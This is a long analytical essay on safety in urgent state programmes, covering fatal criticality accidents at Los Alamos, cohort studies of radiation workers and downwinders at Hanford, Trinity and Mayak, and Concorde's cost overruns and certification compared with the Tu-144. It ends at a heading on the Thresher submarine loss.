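Fear of a German bomb was the Manhattan Project's original reason for haste. In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos because of this. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project carried on building and testing the bomb, as ACHRE notes. The war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people, which gave the project another reason to hurry. But after the German threat disappeared, the project's leaders do not seem to have reconsidered any of the risks they had accepted because of it.

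All 18 plutonium injections took place after the discovery in Strasbourg, and 15 of them took place after Japan's surrender, so the wartime rush can help explain at most the first three.

The wartime deadline also cannot explain two fatal accidents at Los Alamos, because they happened after the war. On 21 August 1945, less than a week after Japan's surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, stacking heavy metal bricks around a plutonium core. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the core, and he was testing how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the core and knocked it away, but died of radiation sickness 25 days later.

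The laboratory then tightened its rules, including by requiring at least two people to be present. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin showed colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over it and had removed the spacers meant to keep a gap, so only a screwdriver blade held the two apart. The screwdriver slipped, which set off a chain reaction. Slotin stopped it by lifting the beryllium off, which probably saved the other seven people in the room, but he died nine days later.

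Los Alamos was preparing for bomb tests in the Pacific that summer, so Slotin's group still had a deadline, but the demonstration was not urgent. He was teaching a colleague who was about to take over his job, and he had done the experiment many times without harm. His confidence resembles what Diane Vaughan later found at NASA, where each safe return made a known fault seem more acceptable. Physicists at Los Alamos called such experiments "tickling the dragon's tail", according to the Nuclear Museum, so they knew the danger well. After Slotin's death the laboratory banned doing them by hand, and operators brought the parts together by remote control from a separate building.

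## What health records show about the American and Soviet bomb programmes

Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died within weeks of their accidents at Los Alamos, so the cause was clear. Most radiation deaths are harder to identify. A cancer can appear decades after exposure, and doctors usually cannot tell it from one with another cause. Researchers can detect the harm only by following thousands of people and checking whether those with higher doses die more often of particular diseases.

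They have done this for workers at Los Alamos and Hanford, and at Mayak, the plant in the Ural Mountains that made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Both countries were rushing to build the same weapon, but the Soviet workers received far more radiation.

### How a cohort study works

A cohort study starts with a list of everyone who worked at a site, usually taken from personnel files. Researchers add each person's radiation dose, mostly from film badges that darkened with exposure, and then search death records over several decades for who died and of what. They measure dose in grays (the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue) or in sieverts, which adjust for how damaging each type of radiation is. For gamma rays the two are equal, and one sievert is 100 rem.

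The simplest test compares the workers' death rate with the national one. *Cancer Mortality through 2005 among a Pooled Cohort of U.S. Nuclear Workers* (Schubauer-Berigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2015) reports 3,971 cancer deaths among 34,278 Hanford workers. At national rates there would have been about 4,600, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.86.

Hanford's workers would have lived longer than average anyway, because employers hire people who are fit enough to work and nuclear sites also screened applicants medically. Epidemiologists call this the *healthy-worker effect*, and it can hide a great deal of harm, so the ratio does not mean that Hanford was good for people. Mayak's workforce was among the most heavily irradiated in the world, yet *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* (Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2015) found that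 men who had worked in its main plants died at only about two-thirds of the national rate between 1998 and 2010. Mayak's workers also had better pay and housing than most Russians, and anyone whom radiation had killed before 1998 was not counted.

A better test compares workers with each other. Researchers usually assume that the death rate rises in a straight line with dose:

rate = baseline × (1 + *β* × dose)

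Here *β* is the excess relative risk. If *β* is 0.5 per sievert, a worker who received 0.2 sieverts has a 10% higher death rate than a similar worker who received none. Comparing workers with one another removes most of the healthy-worker effect, but smoking and other hazards can still distort the result. One such hazard is asbestos, which radiation badges could not record. Kelly-Reif, Bertke and colleagues found in *Ionising radiation and solid cancer mortality among United States nuclear facility workers* that workers at five American sites died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, at 2.75 times the national rate.

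### Los Alamos

The longest-running study began with a few of the men who had handled plutonium during the war. *A Twenty-Seven Year Study of Selected Los Alamos Plutonium Workers* describes 25 of them, most of whom had been science students before the Army drafted them. In 1951 Wright Langham, who had proposed the 1945 plutonium limit, founded a club for workers with a significant amount of plutonium in their bodies. The club was called UPPU, for "You pee Pu" (Pu is plutonium's chemical symbol). According to *On the Front Lines*, members agreed to periodic monitoring, which was still going on in 1995.

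Voelz, Stebbings and colleagues reported on 26 of the wartime workers in *Studies on Persons Exposed to Plutonium* (1978). In a later update, George Voelz and others found that seven had died by the end of 1994, compared with about 16 expected from national death rates. One of the seven had died of bone cancer, which kills roughly one person in 100,000 a year. At that rate, about 0.01 deaths would be expected among 26 men over 50 years. Plutonium settles in bone, so it is a likely cause, although a single death is weak evidence.

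A group of 26 is too small to reveal anything but a very large increase in common cancers. Even a much larger study was inconclusive. In *Mortality Through 1990 Among White Male Workers*, Cox-Devore, Wiggs and colleagues (1994) followed 15,727 Los Alamos men and found that the lung cancer rate was 1.78 times as high in those exposed to plutonium as in the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 3.99, so the data were consistent with anything from a 21% lower rate to one about four times as high.

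*Mortality among workers at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, 1943–2017* has the most complete results. It covers 26,328 people hired by 1980, of whom 60% had died and only 0.1% were lost track of. The study found little evidence that radiation had increased lung cancer or leukaemia, but linked it to cancer of the oesophagus. Among the 6,499 workers with measurable plutonium in their bodies, seven died of bone cancer, compared with about three expected, and the risk rose with dose. The detectable harm from plutonium was therefore about four extra deaths over more than 70 years.

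### Hanford's workers

Schubauer-Berigan and colleagues estimated that Hanford workers received an average gamma dose of 25.7 millisieverts (mSv) over their careers. Half the workers received less than 3.4 mSv, and only 1.4% had a confirmed deposit of radioactive material in the body.

Doses this low are hard to study because the expected effect is small. Kelly-Reif and colleagues combined data on 101,363 workers, 28,412 from Hanford and the rest from three other weapons sites and a naval shipyard. Of these workers, 12,069 had died from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood). They estimated an excess relative risk of 0.19 per sievert, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.52. At the average dose of 26.5 mSv, this would raise the death rate from these cancers by 0.5%, which is very roughly 60 of the 12,069 deaths. The interval includes anything from no extra deaths to about 170.

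The estimate for lung cancer was higher, at 0.65 per sievert, and its interval excluded zero. The estimate for all solid cancers was 2.23 per sievert among people hired from 1960 onwards, more than ten times the figure for the whole group. This may be because badges improved around that time. If the early records often gave the wrong dose, they would have blurred the difference between high and low exposures and made radiation look safer than it was. A weak result is therefore least reassuring for the wartime workers.

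The Million Person Study, a national project covering radiation workers and veterans, may give more precise answers. USTUR (2026), the newsletter of a registry that studies people who absorbed plutonium and uranium at work, describes an analysis of 517,608 people in the study, including 1,517 who died of Parkinson's disease. The risk rose with radiation dose to the brain. The researchers have not yet added Hanford to this analysis or ruled out other explanations.

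### Children downwind of Hanford

Hanford's largest release of radiation to the public resulted directly from haste. Fuel just out of a reactor contains iodine-131, which escapes as a gas when workers dissolve the fuel to extract plutonium. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so cooling the fuel for another 24 days would cut the release by seven-eighths. In 1945 the plant processed fuel after short cooling periods because Los Alamos needed the plutonium. It released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1957, most of it in 1945. The iodine settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands.

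The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, which Scott Davis, Kenneth Kopecky and colleagues published in 2004, examined 3,440 people born near the site between 1940 and 1946. Their average thyroid dose was an estimated 174 milligrays. Thyroid cancer and other thyroid diseases were no more common among those with higher doses.

Many residents did not believe the result, and they had some good reasons. The researchers estimated doses partly from what families remembered, some 50 years later, about how much milk a child drank. Errors in such estimates tend to hide a real effect. The National Academies reviewed a draft in 2000 and concluded that the study was well designed but that the draft had overstated how firmly it ruled out harm. Iodine-131 from the 1986 Chernobyl accident clearly increased thyroid cancer among children, so some cases near Hanford are plausible, although the study makes a large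 epidemic unlikely.

### Trinity

Nobody followed the people who lived near the Trinity test in this way. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model* found that only 17 of the 447 fallout reports in an early bibliography mentioned New Mexico in the title or location. One of the 17, on contamination throughout the state, was secret. Official fallout maps from the 1990s covered only the later tests in Nevada, according to *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, which also maps the fallout from Trinity.

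In 2020 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) published estimates based on a model. Its researchers reconstructed the fallout from old measurements, interviewed older residents about what people ate and drank in the 1940s, and applied cancer risks derived mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. They projected the following numbers of extra cancers among the 581,489 people living in New Mexico in 1945, over their whole lives:

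| Cancer | Extra cases (90% uncertainty interval) | Share of all such cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Solid cancers except thyroid | 210 to 460 | 0.12% to 0.25% |
| Thyroid | 80 to 530 | 3.6% to 20% |
| Leukaemia | Up to 10 | 0.02% to 0.31% |

In the five counties with the most fallout, the test may have caused between 17% and 58% of thyroid cancers.

The Tularosa Basin Downwinders Consortium, a group of residents and their descendants, objected that these numbers were too low. Many families near the site drank rainwater from cisterns and ate food they grew, and the few measurements from 1945 could not show how much radiation each household received. Residents also pointed to a rise in infant deaths in New Mexico in the summer of 1945, which the NCI's cancer estimates did not cover.

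The objection about local doses is strong, and the NCI's researchers acknowledged that their dose estimates were uncertain. But only an enormous error would change their conclusion that Trinity did not cause most cancers in the state. Even if the true number of solid cancers were ten times their upper estimate, it would still be about 2.5% of the total. The infant deaths deserve more research, but statewide figures cannot show whether Trinity caused them. The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006) explains that studies comparing whole areas cannot account for other causes that might have changed at the same time.

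People who lived near the Trinity test waited 80 years for compensation. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 left them out, though it paid people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and later developed certain cancers. Congress extended the law to New Mexico in July 2025. People who lived in the state for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and developed a listed cancer can now claim $100,000, and relatives can claim for those who have died. Claimants do not have to prove that fallout caused the disease. If the NCI's estimate is even roughly right, most of the cancers that qualify had other causes, but no test can tell which ones. Congress chose to pay people whose cancers had other causes rather than refuse people whose cancers were caused by fallout. The extension still excludes people who lived downwind of Hanford.

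### Mayak

Mayak's first reactor started in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb 14 months later. In January 1949 leaking tubes forced the reactor to shut down, and the country did not have enough uranium to reload it. Discarding the irradiated fuel would have protected the staff but delayed the bomb, so workers pulled out the fuel and sorted it for reuse. Efim Slavsky, then the plant's chief engineer, later recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, sat in the reactor hall inspecting the pieces himself.

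Deltour and colleagues put the average external dose in Mayak's main plants at around 200 mGy a year or more until 1953. In those years, the average worker there therefore received about eight times as much radiation in one year as the average Hanford worker did in a career.

The National Academies' *Occupational Radiation Studies* gives a figure for Sellafield, the British site that includes the Windscale piles. *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* (Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues, 2015) gives figures for Mayak.

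| Workforce | Workers | Average external dose over a career (mSv or mGy) |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford, from 1944 | 34,278 | 26 |
| Sellafield, from 1947 | 10,382 | 130 |
| Mayak, hired 1948–1982 | 25,757 | 354 |
| Mayak, hired 1948–1953 | 9,213 | 690 |

The Mayak workers hired by 1953 received a combined dose of about 6,400 person-sieverts (the number of people multiplied by their average dose). *Doses to workers in the United States nuclear weapons program* estimates 1,720 person-sieverts for the entire American programme from 1940 to 1960. The Mayak total includes some later exposure, but most of the dose came from the early years.

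The official American wartime limit came to about 300 mSv a year, and the Soviet limit in 1948 was almost the same. But American managers kept most doses far below the limit, while Mayak's managers let many workers exceed it.

Plutonium inside the body did even more damage. Deltour and colleagues report that Mayak's workers inhaled the most plutonium between 1949 and 1958, when they had no personal respirators. Los Alamos required respirators for some plutonium work in 1944, so even a programme in a great hurry could take this precaution.

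The results clearly show harm. Doctors at Mayak diagnosed about 1,500 workers with chronic radiation sickness, which is caused by repeated high doses. In a group of 14,621 workers, 486 had died of lung cancer by 2008. For a man aged 60, each gray of plutonium radiation to the lungs added 7.4 times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the effect was larger for women. A 2008 analysis by Mikhail Sokolnikov, Ethel Gilbert and others found that each gray to the liver added 2.6 times the normal risk of liver cancer for men and 29 times for women, though the figure for women was very uncertain. Bone cancer also increased with plutonium dose. *Bone Cancers in Mayak Workers* (Koshurnikova, Gilbert and colleagues, 2000) had already reported more bone cancer deaths than expected from either Russian or American rates.

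External radiation had a smaller effect on other organs. Sokolnikov and colleagues estimated an excess relative risk of 0.12 per gray for the remaining solid cancers, or about an 8% increase in risk at the average dose for people hired by 1953.

The Mayak results also help explain why researchers found so little lung cancer from radiation at Los Alamos. The Los Alamos study counted each gray of plutonium radiation as 20 weighted grays, because alpha particles are so damaging. On that scale, Mayak's 7.4 per gray becomes 0.37 per weighted gray. The average lung dose at Los Alamos was 0.029 weighted grays, which would raise the risk by about 1% and account for fewer than ten of the 839 lung cancer deaths. No study of that size could detect such a small increase. The Los Alamos workers were safer mainly because they inhaled less plutonium, so their results don't show that plutonium is harmless.

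### The Techa river and the 1957 explosion

From 1949 to 1956 Mayak discharged about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers used for drinking, fishing and watering cattle. About 95% of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951. The authorities did not tell the villagers what was in the water. They began moving people away in 1953 and eventually resettled about 7,500.

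Researchers have followed nearly 30,000 people who lived along the river. *Is cancer risk of radiation workers larger than expected?*, a review that includes two studies of them, notes that few people in any of the studies it covers received more than a few hundred milligrays. In 2005 Lyudmila Krestinina and colleagues estimated that radiation had caused about 2.5% of the villagers' deaths from solid cancers but more than half of those from leukaemia.

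On 29 September 1957, a waste tank at Mayak exploded after its cooling system failed. Fallout spread over a strip of land where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 of them, many only after months of exposure. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

Hanford stored its most radioactive waste in underground tanks from the start, which spared people downstream the kind of exposure the Techa villagers suffered. Many of those tanks later leaked into the soil, so later generations bore some of the consequences of wartime haste.

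### Did urgency cause the difference?

The two programmes had the same goal, and people in both believed they were in a race, yet the Soviet programme exposed its workers to more than ten times as much radiation as the American one. Urgency alone therefore cannot determine how safe a programme is. DuPont also built Hanford's first reactor faster, in about a year, while Mayak's took about two.

However, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from safety decisions. The Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people and much of its industry in the war, and it had less uranium, equipment and money. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the exposures at Mayak to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials, but that can be only part of the explanation, because the Americans had known even less in 1944. Workers' freedom probably mattered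 too. Many workers at Hanford quit, whereas prisoners built much of Mayak, and its staff needed permission to leave the closed city where they lived.

Changes over time at Mayak are better evidence because they involve a single plant. Average career doses fell from 690 mGy for people hired by 1953 to 162 mGy for those hired between 1959 and 1963, and to 59 mGy for those hired after 1972. The plant became much safer while it was still making plutonium for the arms race with the United States. Better technology accounts for some of the fall in doses, and the pressure may have eased once the Soviet Union had a bomb.

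The quality of the records also limits the comparison. Researchers have plutonium measurements for only about 40% of the workers in Mayak's radiochemical and plutonium plants, and they lost track of 23% of the whole cohort, compared with about 1% in the American study of five sites. Many of those lost had moved away. *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* found that 41% of its 22,377 Mayak workers had left the city. The lists of workers come from the plant's personnel files, so they are unlikely to include most of the prisoners and soldiers who built Mayak and cleaned up after its accidents, and who were among the people least able to refuse dangerous work.

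## Concorde and the Tu-144: cost, schedule and certification records

Concorde needed passengers who chose to fly, whereas most people living near Trinity or Mayak did not know the risk they faced and could not refuse it. No airline could sell tickets for Concorde until it had a certificate of airworthiness. Britain and France built it for prestige and to compete with American and Soviet designs, which made it a mission-driven programme, but certifiers outside the project could keep it out of service. It entered service about six years late and cost several times the original estimate. Its Soviet rival, the Tu-144, flew first but carried passengers for only seven months.

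### A treaty with no way out

According to *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), which draws on cabinet papers and the recollections of officials, engineers and pilots, the British Cabinet approved the aircraft in November 1962 despite serious doubts. R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, reported that most of his committee saw no normal economic case for it. One official remembered Butler telling colleagues that he thought they would go ahead and regret it. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then said he would not let President Charles de Gaulle build it alone.

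The two governments signed a treaty on 29 November. Its seven short articles, published in the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), commit the two countries to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally, but set no limit on cost and give neither country a way to withdraw. A minister confirmed to Parliament in January 1973 that the treaty had no break clause (Hansard, 1973).

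The omission seems to have been deliberate. Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the negotiating, told an official that nobody could start something so large with the French while assuming it would be stopped. A Foreign Office lawyer's colleagues gave her a different reason, that the French usually backed out. Aubrey Jones, the minister who first proposed the partnership in 1959, had hoped the Treasury would find a joint project harder to cancel.

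### The overrun in cash and after inflation

Ministers often had to tell Parliament what they expected development to cost. The figures below cover both countries and come from Hansard (1967, 1969, 1975), except the last figure at 1962 prices, which is a rough calculation.

| Date of estimate | Cash (£ million) | At 1962 prices (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | 150–170 | 150–170 |
| July 1964 | 280 | |
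| March 1967 | 500 | |
| June 1969 | 730 | 480 |
| March 1974 | 1,070 | |
| March 1975 | 1,096 | At least 485 |

The 1969 estimate for Concorde was £730 million, 356% over the 1962 estimate in cash, taking £160 million as the starting point. The 1962 estimate used that year's wages and prices, but the companies had to pay those of later years. Tony Benn, the minister of technology, attributed £210 million of the increase to pay and prices, and £40 million to the devaluation of the pound, which made work done abroad more expensive in sterling. The remaining £320 million, more than half of the increase, was real growth in the cost of the project. Excluding inflation and devaluation, the 1969 estimate was £480 million, 200% over the starting point.

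By 1975 the cash overrun was 585%. British retail prices had risen about 2.26 times since 1962, and dividing the whole £1,096 million by 2.26 gives £485 million, or about three times the original estimate. This is a minimum, because the governments had already spent £853 million by the end of 1974, much of it when prices were lower. Between March 1974 and March 1975 the estimate rose by £26 million because of inflation, although it fell by nearly £40 million in real terms.

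Many accounts give larger overruns. History of Government's *Concorde's first British test flight* (2019) compares a final cost of over £1.3 billion with an original estimate of £70 million. But £70 million looks like an early figure for Britain's half of the cost, which The Engineer's *This week in 1962* put at £75–80 million. One participant whom Owen cites says the cost rose from £170 million to over £1,700 million and calls this an overrun of about 1,000%, though ten times the estimate is an overrun of 900%.

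Concorde's schedule slipped too. In 1962 *The Engineer* forecast a first flight in 1966 and airline service in 1970. Concorde first flew in March 1969 and entered airline service in January 1976.

Much of the real growth in cost came from weight. The payload was only 6% of the aircraft's total weight, compared with about 20% for an ordinary airliner, so if the engines burned 1% more fuel than planned, the aircraft had to carry five fewer passengers. Nick Gardner, who prepared the official cost estimates, recalled that the growing weight required a bigger wheel, which no longer fitted inside the wing, so engineers added a bulge to cover it. The bulge increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a heavier structure to carry the fuel, and then an even bigger wheel. By his count, they completely redesigned Concorde at least twice.

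Some people predicted the overrun. In 1967 Peter Champion, an analyst at the British Aircraft Corporation, used data from other projects to estimate Concorde's final weight, cost and delay. The managing director phoned him one Friday evening and told him to tear the paper up, but came to accept its forecasts over the following months. Champion's weight forecast was only about 1% too low.

The economist John Kay cited Concorde as an example of how political projects suppress honest feedback. Champion's story partly supports him, but bad news did reach ministers. In July 1967 the Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, warned the prime minister that weight, noise, cost and sonic booms "all get worse every time we look at them". Another official recalled that ministers considered cancellation every three to six months. Ministers were fairly well informed but could not find an acceptable way to withdraw.

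### How unusual was the overrun?

Flyvbjerg (2014) reports in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* that nine out of ten very large projects go over budget, and that overruns of up to 50% after inflation are common. Concorde ranks fifth among his 34 notorious examples, with an overrun of 1,100%, behind the Suez Canal, the Scottish Parliament building, the Sydney Opera House and the Montreal Olympics. That overrun would mean a final cost of about £1.9 billion on a £160 million estimate, more than any of the British figures. Because the list consists of bad cases, it cannot show how rare they are.

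Complete sets of projects are more useful for that. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) found an average overrun of 16.5% and a range from 40% under budget to 164% over. Even on the cautious estimate of 200%, Concorde's overrun was larger than any in that study. But builders of roads and tunnels mostly use familiar methods, whereas nobody had built a supersonic airliner before.

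Software may be a fairer comparison for Concorde. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports that the most common result was close to the budget, but that the distribution may have a "fat tail", with extreme overruns far more common than a bell curve would predict. One job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. Owen judges that Concorde's overruns and delays were not exceptional among European aerospace projects. They would have been extraordinary for a railway, but much less so for an aircraft that was beyond existing technology when governments approved it.

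Delay alone probably explains little of Concorde's cost overrun. Flyvbjerg reports that in large construction projects, each extra year was associated with a cost overrun 4.64 percentage points higher. At that rate, six years would add about 28 points, a small part of Concorde's overrun of 200 points or more. Delay may affect aircraft development differently, but the comparison suggests that repeated redesign cost much more than waiting for tests.

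### The 1964 attempt to withdraw

In June 1964, early in Concorde's development, an adviser wrote to the Conservative prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, that the rational course would probably be to drop the aircraft. But The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home on Concorde* (1964) show that the adviser thought this was politically impossible, because the French were determined to continue and Concorde had become a symbol of British modernisation. The Cabinet agreed the next day that Britain could not withdraw for the time being.

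Labour won the election that October and inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit. The new government tried to cancel several expensive prestige projects, including Concorde (Johnman and Lynch, 2002, *A Treaty too Far?*). It announced within ten days of taking office that it wanted to re-examine the project urgently. The aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, was not in the Cabinet and learned of the plan only the night before the Cabinet approved it. The top official in his ministry called the government's methods "a text book example of how not to do it", according to Owen.

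The French protested and hinted that they might sue at the international court in The Hague. The British government's law officers advised that Britain would lose and might have to pay about £200 million, more than the two countries' combined original estimate. In January 1965 Jenkins told Parliament that Britain would stand by the treaty.

Jenkins later heard from senior sources that the French had been about to give in, and he thought a confidential approach could have led to a "quiet funeral". A British official, M. J. Michell, understood that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose in court. Handel Davies, who knew the French officials well, was sure they were ready to sue. These recollections date from decades later and cannot settle what France would have done. The British decision depended on what ministers believed at the time, and the cabinet papers show that they took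 the threat of a lawsuit seriously.

### Did ministers commit the Concorde fallacy?

The *sunk-cost error* means continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. That money is gone whatever happens next, so only future costs and benefits should affect the choice. The error is also called the Concorde fallacy, a name that biologists such as Richard Dawkins popularised in the 1970s when they asked whether animals make the same mistake when deciding whether to desert their young.

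In June 1964 the obstacle to cancelling Concorde was the political consequences, and a few months later it was the legal ones, rather than sunk costs. Very little had been spent. The government's adviser estimated in June that spending would reach no more than £30–50 million by the end of the year, and advised that Britain could write off its half.

In January 1968 ministers again considered leaving. Kossoff (1999), in *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*, reports from cabinet papers that by then they privately regarded it as an enormously expensive folly. Their estimates, which Owen reprints, allow a simple calculation. Cancelling might save about £200 million, but it would cost £50 million in payments to British firms and perhaps another £200 million in damages. If *p* is the chance of losing in court, the expected cost of cancelling in millions of pounds was:

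50 + 200*p*

This is less than the £200 million saving only if *p* is below 75%. The Attorney-General advised that Britain had no legal grounds for withdrawal, so on these figures staying was reasonable. Some ministers objected that the cost of continuing was sure to rise, but the lawyer who had researched the damages explained that the damages would rise too, because Britain would have to compensate France for the cost of its withdrawal.

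The 1974 decision is harder to defend. By then a joint committee of British and French officials had concluded that the market had almost disappeared and that Concorde was not commercially viable. Benn had agreed terms with France in 1968 under which such a finding could help end the project. British officials still thought France would probably sue if Britain withdrew alone, but the two countries could have stopped together. Instead, Prime Minister Harold Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing agreed in July to complete the 16 aircraft already under way. Ken Binning, the British official in charge of Concorde, said they reached agreement in 15 minutes, on the grounds of honour and their countries' deep involvement.

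That reasoning comes close to the sunk-cost error, though jobs and public opinion also mattered. Brian Trubshaw, the chief British test pilot, remembered workers at Bristol passing Benn a note during a mass meeting to remind him that he and they depended on each other for their jobs. Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* examines the crisis of 1974.

The sunk cost fallacy therefore describes most of Concorde's history poorly. Ministers stayed in the project mainly because their predecessors had made the treaty hard to leave. A government planning an AI mission with a partner or a contractor could bind its successors in the same way, even if they reasoned correctly about sunk costs.

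### What the certifiers required

Concorde's managers accepted years of delay to solve technical problems. Test crews flew about 5,500 hours, compared with fewer than 1,500 for the Boeing 747, and their flights included endurance tests on airline routes. At Farnborough in England, engineers put a complete airframe through simulated flights, repeatedly heating and cooling it because in flight the skin reached about 100°C and the aircraft grew by about eight inches.

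Certification affected the design as well as the amount of testing. The Concorde prototype had a metal visor that covered the windscreen after take-off, so the pilots could not see ahead properly. Trubshaw was horrified, but the visor met the existing requirements for supersonic airliners. An official of the US Federal Aviation Administration then told him over a drink that the agency would never certify it. Trubshaw recalled that a transparent visor became possible "almost overnight", although it required a big change to the structure.

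The engine intakes took longer. They had to slow the air from twice the speed of sound to about a third of it before it reached the engine. If they failed, the engine could surge, blowing air back out of the front with great force. On one prototype a surge broke part of the intake. Before the first flight, engineers had recognised that the prototype's intake probably could not pass certification. In flight they also found that the front edge of the wing disturbed the air and could make all four engines surge at once. Finding and testing a new shape added about a year to the intake tests.

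Another engine problem shows why testing mattered. Designers at first decided they did not need to allow for surges in the engine's high-pressure compressor. When that decision looked doubtful, crews deliberately gave an engine too much fuel to cause a surge. Early worst-case estimates suggested the structure could bear only 83% of the load. The test results were less alarming, but engineers strengthened the structure anyway.

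The number of test hours somewhat exaggerates the programme's caution. The later aircraft differed from the prototypes, so crews had to repeat many tests, and they spent more than 400 hours on the intake control system. Most accounts of this work also come from people who were proud of having done it. Even so, Concorde's certifiers had something close to stop authority, since they could refuse a certificate whatever politicians had promised. The British and French certifiers worked for the governments paying for the aircraft, which makes the American official's intervention especially good evidence of outside pressure.

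The treaty may have unintentionally helped safety by making Concorde harder to cancel. Managers who fear cancellation have a reason to hide faults and rush to show progress. Concorde's managers also had no American rival to beat after the United States abandoned its own supersonic airliner in 1971. Delay still hurt sales, because most airlines had chosen the 747 by the time Concorde was ready. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, and only the British and French national airlines bought it. The programme's main conflict was between prestige and cost, more than between speed and safety.

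### The Tu-144

The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. On 3 June 1973, a Tu-144 broke up during a display at the Paris air show, killing all six people on board and eight on the ground. Investigators never established the cause. One theory is that the pilot swerved to avoid a French fighter that was photographing the flight. Others are that the crew attempted too violent a manoeuvre to outdo Concorde's display, or that the controls malfunctioned.

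Aeroflot began carrying passengers on the Tu-144 between Moscow and Alma-Ata in November 1977. In May 1978, a newer version of the aircraft caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two of the crew. Aeroflot ended the Tu-144's passenger service days later, after about 55 flights.

The dates suggest that the Soviet authorities cared a great deal about being first. The Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, and it began carrying mail and freight in December 1975, less than a month before Concorde's first commercial flight. But the dates do not show that haste caused either crash. The Paris aircraft was flying a display, so its loss is weak evidence of how well the design would have worked in ordinary service. Only one of the theories about that crash involves rivalry with Concorde.

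Some of the Tu-144's failings had causes other than haste. Jean Rech, a French engineer on Concorde, said that its designers had chosen an unsuitable type of engine. The aircraft could hold its cruising speed only by continuously burning extra fuel in the exhaust, and its intakes were very heavy and twice as long as Concorde's. He put its range at about half of Concorde's. Rech's work on Concorde may have biased him, but his explanation is specific and accounts for the Tu-144's commercial failure without invoking haste.

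The Soviet state owned the Tu-144's design bureau and the airline that flew it, certified the aircraft, and did not let the press report freely on the project's faults. Concorde had to satisfy an American regulator, and its opponents could question ministers in Parliament and fight it in the New York courts. This difference plausibly made the Tu-144 less safe, though that is unproven.

### Burst tyres and the crash near Paris

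Concorde's long test programme did not remove every serious hazard. On 14 June 1979 tyres burst on an Air France Concorde taking off from Washington, and the debris damaged its wing and fuel tanks. The airlines and manufacturers then improved the landing gear and operating procedures, and French engineers devised a system to warn the crew of a deflated tyre. These changes could make a burst less likely or help the crew respond to one, but they did not strengthen the tanks.

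Owen counts six cases of damage to Concorde's wing tanks before 2000, five of them after tyres burst on take-off. None caused a fire. At a November 1998 seminar whose proceedings Owen edited, the former test pilot Peter Baker named the tyres' vulnerability to objects on the runway as one of three significant problems in the aircraft's development.

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde leaving Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner. A tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire. Two engines lost power, and the aircraft crashed into a hotel in Gonesse less than a minute and a half after the tyre burst. The accident killed 113 people.

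The early investigation found that tyre damage was "not an unlikely event on Concorde" and could lead to structural damage. Engineers and officials had known this for 21 years. They had apparently been reassured by the lack of a fire, much as NASA's managers were with damaged O-rings, a pattern known as the normalisation of deviance. But five such bursts without a fire were weak evidence of safety, as were Apollo's eleven safe flights. The five bursts were compatible with a chance of fire as high as about 45% per burst.

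British Airways resumed its Concorde flights the day after the crash and said it had complete confidence in the aircraft. On 31 July it reported that a meeting of manufacturers and officials had produced no evidence against continuing. It stopped the flights on 15 August, when it learned that the authorities were about to suspend the aircraft's certificates. The authorities suspended them the next day on the advice of French and British accident investigators. The manufacturers then fitted protective liners inside the fuel tanks and shielded electrical wiring near the wheels. Concorde returned to service in November 2001 and retired in 2003.

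The certifiers had let a known hazard persist, and the liners show that engineers could reduce it. The liners might have been harder to make in 1979, and extra weight was a serious problem for an aircraft with such a small payload. There is no sign that a deadline or national prestige decided the matter, since Concorde had been in service for years by then. The certifiers had been able to insist on changes before it carried passengers, but afterwards they let it keep flying with partial repairs and grounded it only after a burst tyre had killed people.

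## Programmes that kept their safety threshold: SUBSAFE and Operation Warp Speed

Concorde's certifiers could keep it out of service until it met their requirements, but once it was carrying passengers they let a known hazard persist for 21 years. The US Navy designed SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, to hold each submarine to the same requirements for its whole life. Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, had to maintain its safety threshold for less time but under heavier political pressure. People often cite both programmes as proof that an urgent state programme can protect safety.

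### The loss of the Thresher

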